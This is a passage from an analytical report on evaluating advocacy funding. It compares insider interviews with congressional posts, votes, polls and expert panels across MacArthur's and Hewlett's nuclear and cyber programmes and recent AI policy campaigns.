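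Having contacts among insiders does not protect an evaluator from beliefs that insiders share. In the European survey, experienced MPs and committee chairs credited the media as much as their colleagues did, so an evaluator who interviewed more of them would have become more confident without becoming more accurate. Teles and Schmitt say, without testing the claim, that members of a policy network generally know fairly well which of their peers are influential, though they warn that rivals judge too harshly and friends too generously. When Whitehurst and colleagues tested similar judgements, insiders gave some credit even to a group that had done nothing.

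Judgement also can't supply a base rate. Teles and Schmitt believed that most advocacy fails, and the random sample of issues supports them, but a systematic study was needed to show how often policy stays the same. A foundation officer who spends her time with advocates on active issues would struggle to see this from her own experience.

Neither interviews nor records are sufficient alone, but an evaluator can use both, and some foundations have commissioned evaluations that do. If the evaluator writes down what insiders expect, and why, before collecting the records, she can use the records to prove them wrong. An evaluator who collects the records first can nearly always find an insider to explain them.

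### When insiders lead, lag or contradict the record

| Situation | How insiders' reports compare with the record | Example | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials are working on an issue that the press has not covered | Lead | Lobbyists told Baumgartner and colleagues about needlestick injuries when little had been published | Interview legislative staff and lobbyists, then watch for hearings and bills |
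| An issue rises and falls between two waves of interviews | Lag, or miss it | A crash puts the school road in the paper for a week, but the next interviews are a year away | Track news and council questions weekly |
| Politicians avoid an issue because they expect no coverage | Lead, since the record shows nothing | Anticipation, as Van Aelst and Walgrave describe it | Ask what people considered raising and why they dropped it |
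| Insiders explain what put an issue on the agenda | Often contradict | MPs rated the media far above what most time series found | Ask about specific cases, and trace who acted first |
| Insiders name the most important issues | Agree on prominent issues but omit most others | Managed care reform would make such a list, and payment rates for clinical social workers would not | Follow a random sample of issues for comparison |
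| Insiders say an issue is moving, but no bill or hearing follows | Lead or contradict, and only time will show which | Policy had not changed on most lobbied issues after four years | Set a date in advance for checking the prediction |

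## Evaluations of nuclear and cyber policy funding that combined interviews with records

Foundations that fund work on nuclear weapons and cybersecurity, like those that fund work on frontier AI, depend heavily on what insiders tell them. The subjects are technical, a small number of officials make the decisions, and the public may ignore the issues for years. In the most ambitious of these evaluations, evaluators checked insiders' accounts against what members of Congress posted online and how they voted.

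### Who the MacArthur evaluators interviewed

Between October 2014 and June 2020 the MacArthur Foundation made 228 nuclear grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. It wanted countries to stop producing the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, and then to eliminate their stocks. Under its plan, research and meetings would first make officials better informed. By 2025 the "nuclear regime" (the treaties, institutions and norms that govern nuclear weapons and materials) would be stable, and by 2030 governments would be negotiating an agreement to end production.

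In 2017 the MacArthur Foundation hired ORS Impact, a Seattle firm formerly called Organizational Research Services, to evaluate the programme. The firm had earlier run bellwether interviews on library funding and education reform, but it did not use them here. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) relied on 146 ordinary interviews, along with surveys, focus groups, documents and two studies of Congress. A methods annex published by the foundation describes who took part in the interviews and how the evaluators found them.

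| Group | Approached | Took part | How the evaluators found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 85 | 77, in 87 interviews | From a list of 118, with advice from the foundation |
| Fellows whom the programme paid to work in congressional offices | 16 | 14 | From the list of 18 fellows |
| American and European officials | 40 | 21 | Mostly through grantees, who named officials they had dealt with |
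| Outside experts | 41 | 24 | From about 60 names, with advice from the foundation and grantees |

Grantees and fellows gave 101 of the 146 interviews, or 69 percent, and both groups had reason to want MacArthur's funding to continue. The annex acknowledges this and presents officials as a source of "objective input" about what the grantees had achieved. But the grantees had suggested those officials and could decline to name anyone if an interview might harm a relationship, so an official who found a grantee's briefings useless was unlikely to be on the list. The evaluators also rarely reached anyone above senior staff level, and interviewed no officials from non-Western governments.

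Officials chosen this way can confirm that a meeting took place and say whether it was useful, but they can't show how many other officials had never heard of the grantees. An evaluator could have learned that from people with no connection to the programme.

The evaluators did not mask the topic either. The interview guides for grantees and fellows, which the MacArthur Foundation (2021) published, mention nuclear issues from the start. Fellows had to judge how prominent nuclear issues were "in the minds of" members of Congress and their staff, and whether that had changed since they arrived. These questions are about salience, but the fellows answering them spent all day on nuclear policy in offices that had asked for a nuclear specialist. The guide for grantees includes a question about what signs there were that their work had been "persuasive or influential", which assumes that there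 were some, although it also covers setbacks.

The evaluators compared what grantees, officials and outside experts said about the same events, then met to discuss the themes, weigh the sources and reach a consensus. They called their approach "constructivist", meaning that they did not expect the data to yield a single truth. That is reasonable for a question such as whether a dialogue with Russian experts was worthwhile. But their synthesis does not report how many people in each group held each view, so readers cannot tell whether the 21 officials were less impressed than the grantees.

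Gienapp and colleagues wrote that members of Congress and staff, including some who had hosted fellows, reported knowing more about nuclear issues. But according to the annex, the evaluators could not speak to the members who hosted fellows or to their staff. The hosts' reports may have come through the fellows, who had an interest in saying that their hosts had learned from them.

### What members of Congress said

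Protagonist, a firm that analyses public debate, studied how members of Congress talked about nuclear issues. It collected posts on Twitter (now X) from more than 700 official accounts of members and committees, from January 2016 to November 2019. Software filtered the collection from about 1.7 million pieces of data to about a million. Protagonist then searched for nuclear terms, such as "plutonium", "first strike" and "Iran deal", and kept about 6,500 posts that were detailed enough to reveal a point of view.

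Protagonist sorted these into narratives, or general ways of talking about the subject. One, "Upholding Regime Principles", covered support for disarmament, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Another, "Maintain U.S. Strategic Position", stressed American strength. Protagonist used separate categories for nuclear energy and waste. It also identified 32 members who posted about nuclear matters unusually often and regularly, and examined whose narratives changed over time.

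Nuclear issues made up less than 1 percent of what members said in public. The number who posted about them frequently and consistently rose from 17 in 2016 to 27 in 2019, but most of the 27 took positions that did not support the regime. Eleven members qualified as "narrative champions" of its principles. Members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee talked about nuclear issues more than members of the other key committees and became less supportive over time.

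Counting only the members who spoke up would have shown a rise of more than half. Protagonist also recorded what they said and found that much of the additional attention came from people on the other side. Interviews with grantees and their contacts could easily have missed this. Posts are also dated, are written without the evaluator in mind, and cover members whom no grantee has met.

But Protagonist's categories combined framing with support. One member might write that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran will stop Iran from getting a bomb, and another that it gives Iran a path to one. Both describe the problem as the spread of nuclear weapons, but a coder looking for support for the regime might put them on opposite sides. If the second member later endorses the agreement, she will have changed her position without changing her framing. To measure framing, an evaluator needs separate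 codes for the problem a speaker describes and the policy the speaker favours.

There were also too few posts to follow most individuals, since 6,500 posts across 700 accounts average about nine per account over nearly four years. This is enough to compare parties or committees, but an apparent change in a typical member's language might rest on two or three posts. Members also choose what to post with their public image in mind, as the annex points out, so a member who worked quietly on a nuclear bill might not appear at all.

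Events may explain some of the rise. President Trump withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018 and met North Korea's leader in 2018 and 2019. A quarter of the posts mentioned Iran and 10 percent mentioned North Korea. Only 4 percent mentioned Russia, although Russia and the United States hold about 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. Protagonist could have recounted the frequent speakers without the posts about Iran to see whether interest in nuclear policy as a whole had grown.

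The Twitter data also began after the grants did. Protagonist could have gone back to March 2013, but members of Congress used Twitter too inconsistently before 2016. The official record of speeches in Congress goes back to the nineteenth century, so an evaluator could have coded floor speeches from before the programme and compared them with later ones. Floor speeches are a narrower source, but a rise in posts since 2016 may partly reflect politicians' greater use of Twitter.

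### How members voted

Foreign Policy for America, an advocacy organisation that publishes a scorecard of Congress every two years, built a special version for the evaluators. It covered six Congresses from 2009 onward, including the years before the programme.

The organisation collected all legislation on nuclear issues and sorted it into 12 categories. It then coded each bill as consistent or inconsistent with the principles of disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use, following guidance from ORS Impact and information from the foundation's staff. Bills that were neither were labelled "complex" and left out of the scores. Each member's score was the percentage of their votes and co-sponsorships that agreed with those principles. A second score counted only bills co-sponsored by at least a tenth of the chamber (10 senators or 44 representatives).

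This solves one problem with policymaker ratings, because a member who opposes the programme's aims gets a lower score than one who has no record. Like the Aspen Institute's scorecard of champions, it is also easy to check. But a percentage shows little about how much a member cares. If the score counts only the bills a member acted on, a senator whose only action is to co-sponsor one friendly resolution scores 100 percent, while one who takes 20 decisions, 16 of them friendly, scores 80 percent despite doing far more. The scores also leave out speeches, letters and committee work.

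A member's percentage can also change when their views have not, because each Congress votes on different bills. Scores will fall if party leaders bring an easy resolution to the floor one year and a divisive budget amendment the next. Comparing members with colleagues who voted on the same bills removes this problem, but following the same members over time does not.

In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. Nine of the 18 fellows had served in the Senate, so the hosts were a small minority of the 100 senators. But senators who plan to introduce nuclear bills have good reason to ask for a nuclear specialist, and the evaluators admitted that they could not tell whether the fellows had influenced the bills or whether these senators would have introduced them anyway. The evaluators had records going back to 2009, so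 they could have compared each host's bills before and after the fellow arrived, and done the same for members who had shown an equal interest in nuclear policy but had no fellow. The synthesis does not include such a comparison.

### Where the interviews and records agreed

The evaluators used both studies of Congress to check what people had told them.

| Question | Interviews | Posts | Votes and bills |
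|---|---|---|---|
| How much attention does Congress give nuclear issues? | Little: one official said they were "very low on people's priorities" | Less than 1 percent of members' public output | Limited legislation |
| Does opinion follow party lines? | Yes | Yes, with extreme differences | Yes, mostly |
| Is support growing? | Grantees and some staff reported greater awareness | More frequent speakers, but most were unsupportive | Little sign of new leadership |
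| Did the grantees make a difference? | They said so, and officials confirmed some cases | Cannot show this | Hosts of fellows introduced more bills, for unclear reasons |

The sources agreed on how much attention Congress paid and where the parties stood. Insiders in earlier studies also answered this kind of question well. The agreement is more convincing because the sources are prone to different errors. Grantees might exaggerate interest in their own subject, and members of Congress might avoid the subject on Twitter, but both sources indicated that attention was low.

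The clearest disagreement was over causes. Grantees said the Trump administration had made it harder to reach officials in Washington and abroad. Some officials said the grantees did not always understand what drove members' decisions or when to approach them. Both may be right. If the officials are right about timing, a grantee could do better by following the congressional calendar, but it could do little about an unreceptive president except wait.

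For particular policies, the evaluators compared grantees' claims with what officials said. One case was a South Carolina plant meant to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees had argued for years that the fuel would make it easier for others to obtain plutonium, and that there were safer ways to dispose of the surplus. Meanwhile the projected cost rose from $1.5 billion to $30 billion. In 2017 Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction, and the project closed in 2018. Officials confirmed that the grantees had shaped the debate, and the evaluators counted this as one of the programme's successes.

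Cost is a rival explanation, since a project that has become 20 times as expensive is in danger whether or not anybody worries about proliferation. The evaluators noted that the final decision came under an administration generally hostile to the grantees' policy goals. This fits the cost explanation better than a sudden concern about plutonium. The grantees may still have mattered, since they also publicised the cost. To find out, an evaluator could check which arguments members and the energy department gave in hearings, and whether their figures came from the grantees or from the government's own auditors.

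The evidence of influence is stronger for research on submarine fuel. Grantees proposed that Congress pay for research into running naval reactors on low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to use in a weapon. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019, despite resistance from naval officials. Congressional staff confirmed the grantees' influence. Few other people seem likely to have pressed for such a specific step, so there are fewer rival explanations to rule out. But the step is small, and the submarines still run on highly enriched uranium.

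### No "line of sight" to the main goal

Gienapp and colleagues asked whether the programme had a "line of sight" to its later goals, meaning that progress so far made them likely. They found good evidence for the programme's early steps. Grantees had produced credible proposals, officials had used them, and unofficial talks had kept some contact going between countries whose governments were barely speaking. But they found no clear line of sight to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement on nuclear materials by 2030.

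The evaluators used four measures of a stable regime. The number of countries with nuclear weapons had not risen and the number of weapons had changed little, though the evaluators could not link either fact to the grants. The results on the other two measures were poor. The United States had left the Iran agreement, a treaty banning medium-range missiles and a treaty allowing observation flights, and officials and experts described the regime as unstable. Estimated world stocks of highly enriched uranium fell from about 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, but the margin of error was more than 100 tonnes in each year. Plutonium stocks rose slightly. The evaluators found no link between the grants and the size of either stock.

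A line of sight is a forecast, and much of this one depended on an election. The 2025 target assumed that Americans would elect a president in 2020 who supported the regime, and that stabilising it would take that president's whole term. The evaluators described the prospects for renewing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, as poor. The two countries extended it for five years in February 2021, soon after Joe Biden took office. The extension did not put the programme on track, but it shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated when it depends on who is in power.

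The evaluators also surveyed all 118 grantees about the long-term goals, but only 53 replied. Interviews had shown that many grantees knew little about the foundation's strategy when they received their grants. Some disagreement about the line of sight may therefore have arisen because the grantees were not all working toward the same goals.

In a later summary, *Nuclear Challenges*, the MacArthur Foundation wrote that the evaluation had found a "significant impact" by grantees on reducing nuclear risk. It also reported the missing line of sight. The claim of significant impact goes further than the evaluators did. They credited grantees with proposals, dialogue and a few national decisions, and said that the regime as a whole was considerably weaker than when the programme began.

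### MacArthur's exit

MacArthur announced in early 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work. Joan Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a MacArthur grantee, said the foundation estimated that it provided about 45 percent of the philanthropic money in the field. She expected its departure to weaken many already fragile organisations. The foundation spent a further $30 million on 52 final grants. According to a MacArthur Foundation summary of their evaluation, the programme ended "at a sensitive moment", when nuclear risks had increased.

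ORS Impact suggested clearer goals, more cooperation among grantees, and public pressure to complement private meetings with officials. It also listed several opportunities for further work and did not recommend leaving. The foundation treated the evaluation as one of several inputs to its decision to leave, and its "Big Bets", including this one, were always temporary.

Others could still take the finding as a verdict on nuclear advocacy in general. The MacArthur Foundation warned on the page presenting the results that the evaluators had not assessed the wider field or grantees' work in general, and called any broader application "a misuse of this report". A Wilson Center publication describes scepticism that civil society can reduce nuclear risk, and says that MacArthur and the Hewlett Foundation, a Californian funder, left the field because they could not measure enough progress towards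 their policy goals. This explanation is doubtful for Hewlett, which had planned its nuclear programme as temporary from the start.

The warning is fair about the two dates. A programme can fail to bring about a global agreement by 2030 while its grantees do useful work, and another funder with more modest aims might judge the same organisations a success. The warning is less convincing about the limits the evaluators described. According to the methods annex, MacArthur's grantees included a large share of the organisations working to reduce nuclear risk. If these groups could rarely reach heads of government or create opportunities when leaders were uninterested, other funders should expect similar difficulties, though they should not conclude that money for nuclear policy is wasted.

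### Hewlett's nuclear programme

Hewlett's Nuclear Security Initiative made 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years, the last in 2014. *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (ORS Impact, 2015) draws on interviews with 35 people: 15 grantees, 7 foundation staff and advisers, 4 other funders, and 9 experts and leaders in the field. Policymakers were not a separate category. The evaluation also draws on 720 reports by grantees and programme officers, but does not include an analysis of votes or speeches.

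The evidence for the programme's main success came only from insiders. Grantees, funders and advisers said that the programme had given the field a "campaign mentality", in which researchers, advocates and communications staff worked together, and that this had been fundamental to winning approval of New START in 2010. ORS Impact concluded that the campaign approach had directly contributed to the treaty's success, though Hewlett was probably not the only reason for it.

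The treaty needed two thirds of the Senate, which approved it by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. President Obama had made nuclear security a priority, and in 2007 four senior statesmen, two of them Republicans, had called for a world free of nuclear weapons. To judge the campaign's contribution, an evaluator would want to know why those 13 senators voted for the treaty and whether the campaign had reached them. The evaluators did not report asking the senators' former aides, who could have said whom the senators heard from.

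Interviewees also had trouble telling who had funded what. Many did not know that Hewlett's grants had enabled Ploughshares Fund, another foundation, to coordinate the campaign. They could therefore have denied credit to a funder of important work because it kept a low profile. An evaluator can avoid this by asking insiders which organisations mattered and then checking grant records to see who funded them.

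The evaluators' questions may also have influenced what people remembered. Grantees first described the work on relations between the United States and China, and on agreements within NATO, as stalled or unsuccessful. After further questioning, they mentioned progress such as a common language for discussing nuclear security. ORS Impact thought that grantees had overlooked these gains because nobody had set them as targets. This is plausible, but grantees who have just admitted failure to their funder's evaluator will also be glad to name something that went well. Comparing American and Chinese officials' statements from before and after the dialogues could have shown whether the two sides had begun to use the same terms.

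Hewlett had set more than 100 policy targets, and programme officers judged that over 80 percent of grants had met theirs. ORS Impact questioned how candid the underlying reports were, because a grantee that admitted missing a target might lose its funding. It also criticised the foundation for keeping ratification of a nuclear test ban treaty as a target after the political opportunity had passed. Interviewees had noticed this, and regular checks for Senate action on the treaty would have shown it too.

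ORS Impact recommended that funders set interim targets, such as stronger relationships with officials or shared goals among countries. It treated the arms-control debates of the period mainly as the setting for the grantees' work. It partly attributed stalled targets to external events or a closed political window, but it credited the Senate's approval of New START mainly to the campaign. To know whether these judgments were right, the evaluators would have had to test both explanations, political conditions and the campaign, on the successes and the failures.

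### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

Hewlett launched its Cyber Initiative in 2014 to build expertise in cybersecurity policy. An evaluation in 2018 drew on more than 30 grantees and outside experts. Informing Change, a consultancy, carried out the final evaluation and listed the foundation's staff, grantees, consultants and fellow funders as interviewees. These people could say how well the foundation ran its programme, whether universities kept their new courses going, and which organisations needed more money.

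The Hewlett Foundation concluded that it had both created interest in cyber policy and benefited from interest that arose for other reasons. This is likely true, but it does not show how much of the interest would have arisen anyway. Hackers stole the records of millions of American government employees in 2015, and Russian hackers interfered in the presidential election the following year. Officials would have wanted advice on cybersecurity even without Hewlett.

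People who work in the field cannot easily separate the effects of the foundation's money from those of the hacking, because either could have produced the extra conferences, students and job offers they see. Interviews with bellwethers unconnected to the programme, perhaps 40 in 2014 and another 40 in 2018, could at least have shown how far interest had spread outside it.

A rise in unprompted mentions of cybersecurity would have measured growing interest but not its cause. To investigate the cause, the evaluator could have asked everyone who named the subject how they first came to take it seriously and whom they would call for advice. Suppose the number naming cybersecurity rose from 8 to 24. If 20 of the 24 said that a hacking incident had caught their attention, and only 3 would call someone at an organisation that Hewlett funded, the rise was mostly due to events rather than the foundation's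 work. If 15 would call a grantee, the foundation had probably helped officials to respond, even if hacking incidents had prompted their interest.

That would still not rule out the effect of the grantees' existing reputations, since an official might have called a well-known university in 2014 as well. The evaluator would need the same answers from the first wave of interviews, and a list of experts at similar organisations that Hewlett did not fund. If calls to both groups had risen by about the same amount by 2018, the rise probably came from demand rather than the grants. These interviews would have been cheap compared with the programme, but the first wave had to take place in 2014, before anyone knew how much interest there would be.

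## What insiders and expert panels have said about AI policy

Hewlett interviewed officials about cybersecurity before interest in it grew. Foundations that fund work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, may have missed their chance to do the same. No bellwether round on AI appears to have been published. A foundation may have run one privately, but nobody else could check it or use it as a baseline. The public evidence consists mainly of polls of congressional staff, advocates' accounts of their own meetings, and panels of AI experts.

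### Polls of congressional staff

The closest thing to a repeated bellwether study is the Canvass, an online poll of senior aides in the US Congress that the firm LSG runs for Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) lists five waves among congressional staff that year and five among lobbyists. The aides hold jobs that require them to follow many issues, such as chief of staff, legislative director and press secretary. Each wave covers so many topics that no respondent would guess which one an evaluator cared about. But the questions come with lists of answers, so the poll can't show which issues aides would raise unprompted, and Punchbowl News doesn't report whether the same aides answer each time.

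Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) asked 85 aides whether Congress was likely to pass legislation on each of ten subjects in 2026. Twenty-five percent thought it likely for preemption of state AI rules, meaning a federal law that overrides what states have passed, and 56 percent thought it likely for reform of cryptocurrency markets. Eleven percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans thought preemption likely. If the aides were a random draw, the 95 percent interval would be about 16 to 34 percent for the overall preemption figure and about 10 to 44 points for the gap between the parties. The parties' expectations did differ, but the overall figure is imprecise.

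Limits on semiconductor exports, which affect who can build large AI models, got 23 percent. Nineteen percent of aides answered "I don't know", the highest share for any of the ten subjects and almost four times the share for preemption. This rough measure of awareness suggests that many senior aides were not following chip exports closely.

Two other editions also asked about AI legislation. One dates from May 2024 at the latest, and the other from April 2026.

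| Edition | What the aides judged | Deadline | Thought it likely | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, May 2024 or earlier | AI regulation | End of that year | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| November 2025 | Preemption of state AI rules | End of 2026 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), April | Federal AI framework | End of the 119th Congress, in January 2027 | 11% | 5% | 18% |

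These figures don't establish a rise and then a fall, because the pollsters changed the wording. A "framework" could include preemption or leave it out, and "regulation" could mean almost anything. The party that expected action also changed, probably because Republicans hoping to override state laws and Democrats hoping to regulate developers had different bills in mind. But the pollsters worded the item on protecting children online almost identically in November and April, so its figures, 40 and 43 percent, can be compared.

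The April poll also asked aides to choose from a list the three issues that would matter most to voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. Punchbowl News reported that 6 percent chose "artificial intelligence/data centers", against 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living. The question measures what aides think voters care about, which may differ from what their own offices are working on. It also combines two issues, so an aide whose constituents are angry about a data centre's electricity use and an aide worried about losing control of AI systems would tick the same box.

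A reading from April may also be badly out of date. In the Canvass, the share of congressional staff who put Governor Gavin Newsom in their top three picks to emerge as leader of the Democratic Party rose from 22 percent in April 2025 to 51 percent in June and 82 percent in November. If Punchbowl News kept to its 2025 schedule, it polled aides again in June and September 2026, and those results would be worth finding.

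The aides' forecasts have a fair record. In February 2025, 56 percent thought a government shutdown was likely that year, as did 79 percent in September, and one happened. They also picked the winners of the governors' races in New Jersey and Virginia. But Punchbowl News chose these examples for a year-end review, and both races had clear favourites. The ten bills in the November poll are a better test because the list was fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. An evaluator could score all ten in January 2027.

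Readers also need to know whose opinion a poll records. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* reported a Canvass result as the view of "most lawmakers", although aides had answered the questions. Some Canvass questions are about the member's views and others are about the aide's own. An evaluator who confused the two might attribute an aide's opinion to a senator.

A second poll shows how much wording can matter. In February 2026 HillFaith, a Christian ministry to congressional aides, publicised a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey in which 57 percent of aides wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules on AI, and few people will reject an option described as reasonable. HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) does not give the number of respondents. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports almost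 identical support among Republican and Democratic aides, at 57.5 and 57 percent, whereas the Canvass found a 27-point gap on preemption. The two results are compatible because the CNCT poll measured what aides wanted and the Canvass measured what they expected Congress to do.

### Advocates' meetings with officials

People who lobby on AI have talked to far more officials than any evaluator has, but they announce their subject at the start. In May and June 2023, an advocate who writes online as Akash held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff about the risks of AI. He wanted to know how policymakers were thinking about extinction and other catastrophes. The discussion under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* includes a hopeful reading, that Congress had no settled views on AI and was unusually open, and a reader's warning that "many staffers are hired for skill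 at pretending that they're listening". Coffman and Reed would give their lowest confidence score to enthusiasm expressed in meetings like these.

In Britain, the AI policy network Appraise commissioned YouGov to survey MPs in 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reports that only 6 percent of the 108 MPs surveyed thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI. These answers don't show whether AI was a priority for MPs. Repeating the questions would show whether attitudes in the House of Commons have changed, though the 2024 general election replaced about half its members.

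ControlAI, which campaigns for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, had no contacts in Parliament when it began asking British legislators in December 2024 to sign a statement on AI. The statement names extinction as a risk from AI and describes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 legislators had signed. An assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum compares this campaign with eight others in Britain. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and includes some of its staff. They declared this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They concluded that further funding was likely to be among the most cost-effective options for anyone worried about extinction.

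The assessment puts ControlAI's recruitment at about 94 legislators a year, level with the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union. But the People's Pledge figure consists entirely of MPs, whereas only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 legislators are MPs. Another 32 sit in devolved legislatures, and the rest are in the House of Lords.

| Campaign | Period | All legislators per year | MPs per year |
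|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | About 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature bill) | About 5½ years | 45 | About 35 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. This comparison may overstate ControlAI's performance, because campaigns tend to recruit the most willing people in their first year or so, and Zero Hour's rate is an average over five years. But ControlAI had only about three staff working on Parliament, and lgonza compared it with well-known, relatively successful campaigns on familiar subjects, which is a demanding standard.

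A signatory supports a text that somebody else wrote, but might not name AI among the country's top three issues or describe the problem as extinction in her own words. About 48.5 percent of legislators who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, but those who accept a meeting are probably friendlier than those who ignore the invitation. In late July 2026, Fortune (2026) still put the number of backers at "more than 125", so either recruitment had slowed or the magazine was using an old count.

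An amendment to a government cybersecurity bill is better evidence. On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of 11 MPs proposed giving ministers a last-resort power to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organisation's input. An evaluator could compare the dated public text with ControlAI's drafts to see which clauses came from the campaign. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza's assessment appeared, so it shows that some MPs acted on the issue, but not yet whether a majority would.

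### What panels of experts have judged

The largest Delphi study on AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers the risks themselves and ran for three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, had no influence on the results. Many of the panellists are also listed as authors.

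Each expert also chose three top concerns from the full list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so experts chose the top concern only about twice as often as chance would predict. Even specialists evidently don't see "AI risk" as one issue, so an evaluator who codes a legislator's remark as "concerned about AI" would group people worried about bioweapons with those worried about monopolies.

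Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain some of the difference, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from all 24 risks.

The study's agreement figures also need careful interpretation. The study counted a judgement as consensus when 90 percent of scores fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. For ratings of how vulnerable various groups are, 81 percent of the judgements with a median of 5 met that test, compared with 14 percent of those with a median of 3. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because a median of 5 means that about half the panel or more gave the same answer, whereas a median of 3 can come from a panel split between 1 and 5.

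None of this measures what governments are paying attention to. When the experts gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for addressing the risks, they were describing who ought to act. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) is more useful to an advocacy evaluator because it compares the panel's ratings with what US federal documents cover, to find where experts see high vulnerability and policy is thin. Such a gap can show an advocate where to work, but not whether officials have noticed it.

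In Europe, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round policy Delphi with 29 experts in mid-2024. The study looked for the questions on which people disagreed most, such as gaps in EU rules and whether Europe needs an industrial policy for AI, and asked panellists how feasible and desirable various options were. The researchers also invited officials from the European Commission department that handles digital policy. These officials are insiders, but they may have been judging the feasibility of their own department's work, and few people from industry took part who could have challenged their judgments.

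The table sets the main items against the standards of a bellwether study.

| Evidence | Who answered | Was AI concealed beforehand? | Open questions? | Same people again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punchbowl News, 2025 | 85 senior congressional aides | In effect, among many topics | No | Not reported |
| HillFaith, 2026 | Congressional aides, number not given | Not reported | No | Not reported |
| Appraise, 2023 | 108 British MPs | Not reported | No | No |
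| Akash, 2023 | Staff in 50 to 70 meetings | No | Yes, in conversation | Not reported |
| lgonza, 2026 | 125 British legislators, by signing | No | No | No |
| *Governing rapid technological change*, 2024 fieldwork | 29 European experts | No | Partly, through written reasons | Yes, over two rounds |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 fieldwork | 272 AI experts | No | Partly, through written reasons | Yes, over three rounds |

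The studies that questioned the same people more than once did so within a few months to refine one judgement, and did not track change over time.

### Attention in bills, hearings and lobbying

The public record is much larger than this thin interview evidence. Legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. In June two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft framework for frontier models of almost 270 pages. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) reported that AI-related lobbying income in Washington reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, and its *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reported that lobbyists were moving their effort from the White House to Congress in March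 2026.

Both measures show that AI as a whole had become a busy subject, but they are weaker evidence of attention to frontier AI governance. State bills cover subjects from chatbots to hiring software, and a dominant subject of the 2025 lobbying was preemption, which many of the companies paying for the lobbying wanted in order to escape state rules. An evaluator who counted the growth in lobbying as progress for a safety campaign would be counting its opponents' work. Industry was also active in Britain, where lgonza's assessment cites more than 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry over roughly the period of ControlAI's campaign.

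Hearings need sorting in the same way. A committee's choice of witnesses is evidence of how it frames an issue, and unlike a legislator's recollection, it has a date. When a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" in 2026, the concerns included military models that might refuse to take lethal action, the use of AI in the war with Iran, and AI's energy demands, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that people could not control superintelligence, and its chair invited him and another witness to help members "gaze into the future".

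### How legislators describe the problem

Legislators can frame an issue the same way and still disagree about policy. An article carried by ArcaMax describes how members of both parties now often say America is in a race with China over AI, but use the claim to defend very different positions. At a House Foreign Affairs hearing, the Republican Andy Barr warned of "losing the AI race" because of China's new coal-fired power plants. As with the posts about the Iran agreement, coders would have to record framing and policy separately.

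By September the two party leaders in the House were describing different problems. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could choose to slow down themselves, but that a moratorium would lose the country its edge over China. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action to slow things down and protect Americans' health and safety. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), the source for these remarks, also reports that Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both called for restrictions on the technology at the same Washington event. Party is therefore a poor guide to how people frame AI policy, and an evaluator who interviewed only the leaders' staff would miss this agreement between right and left.

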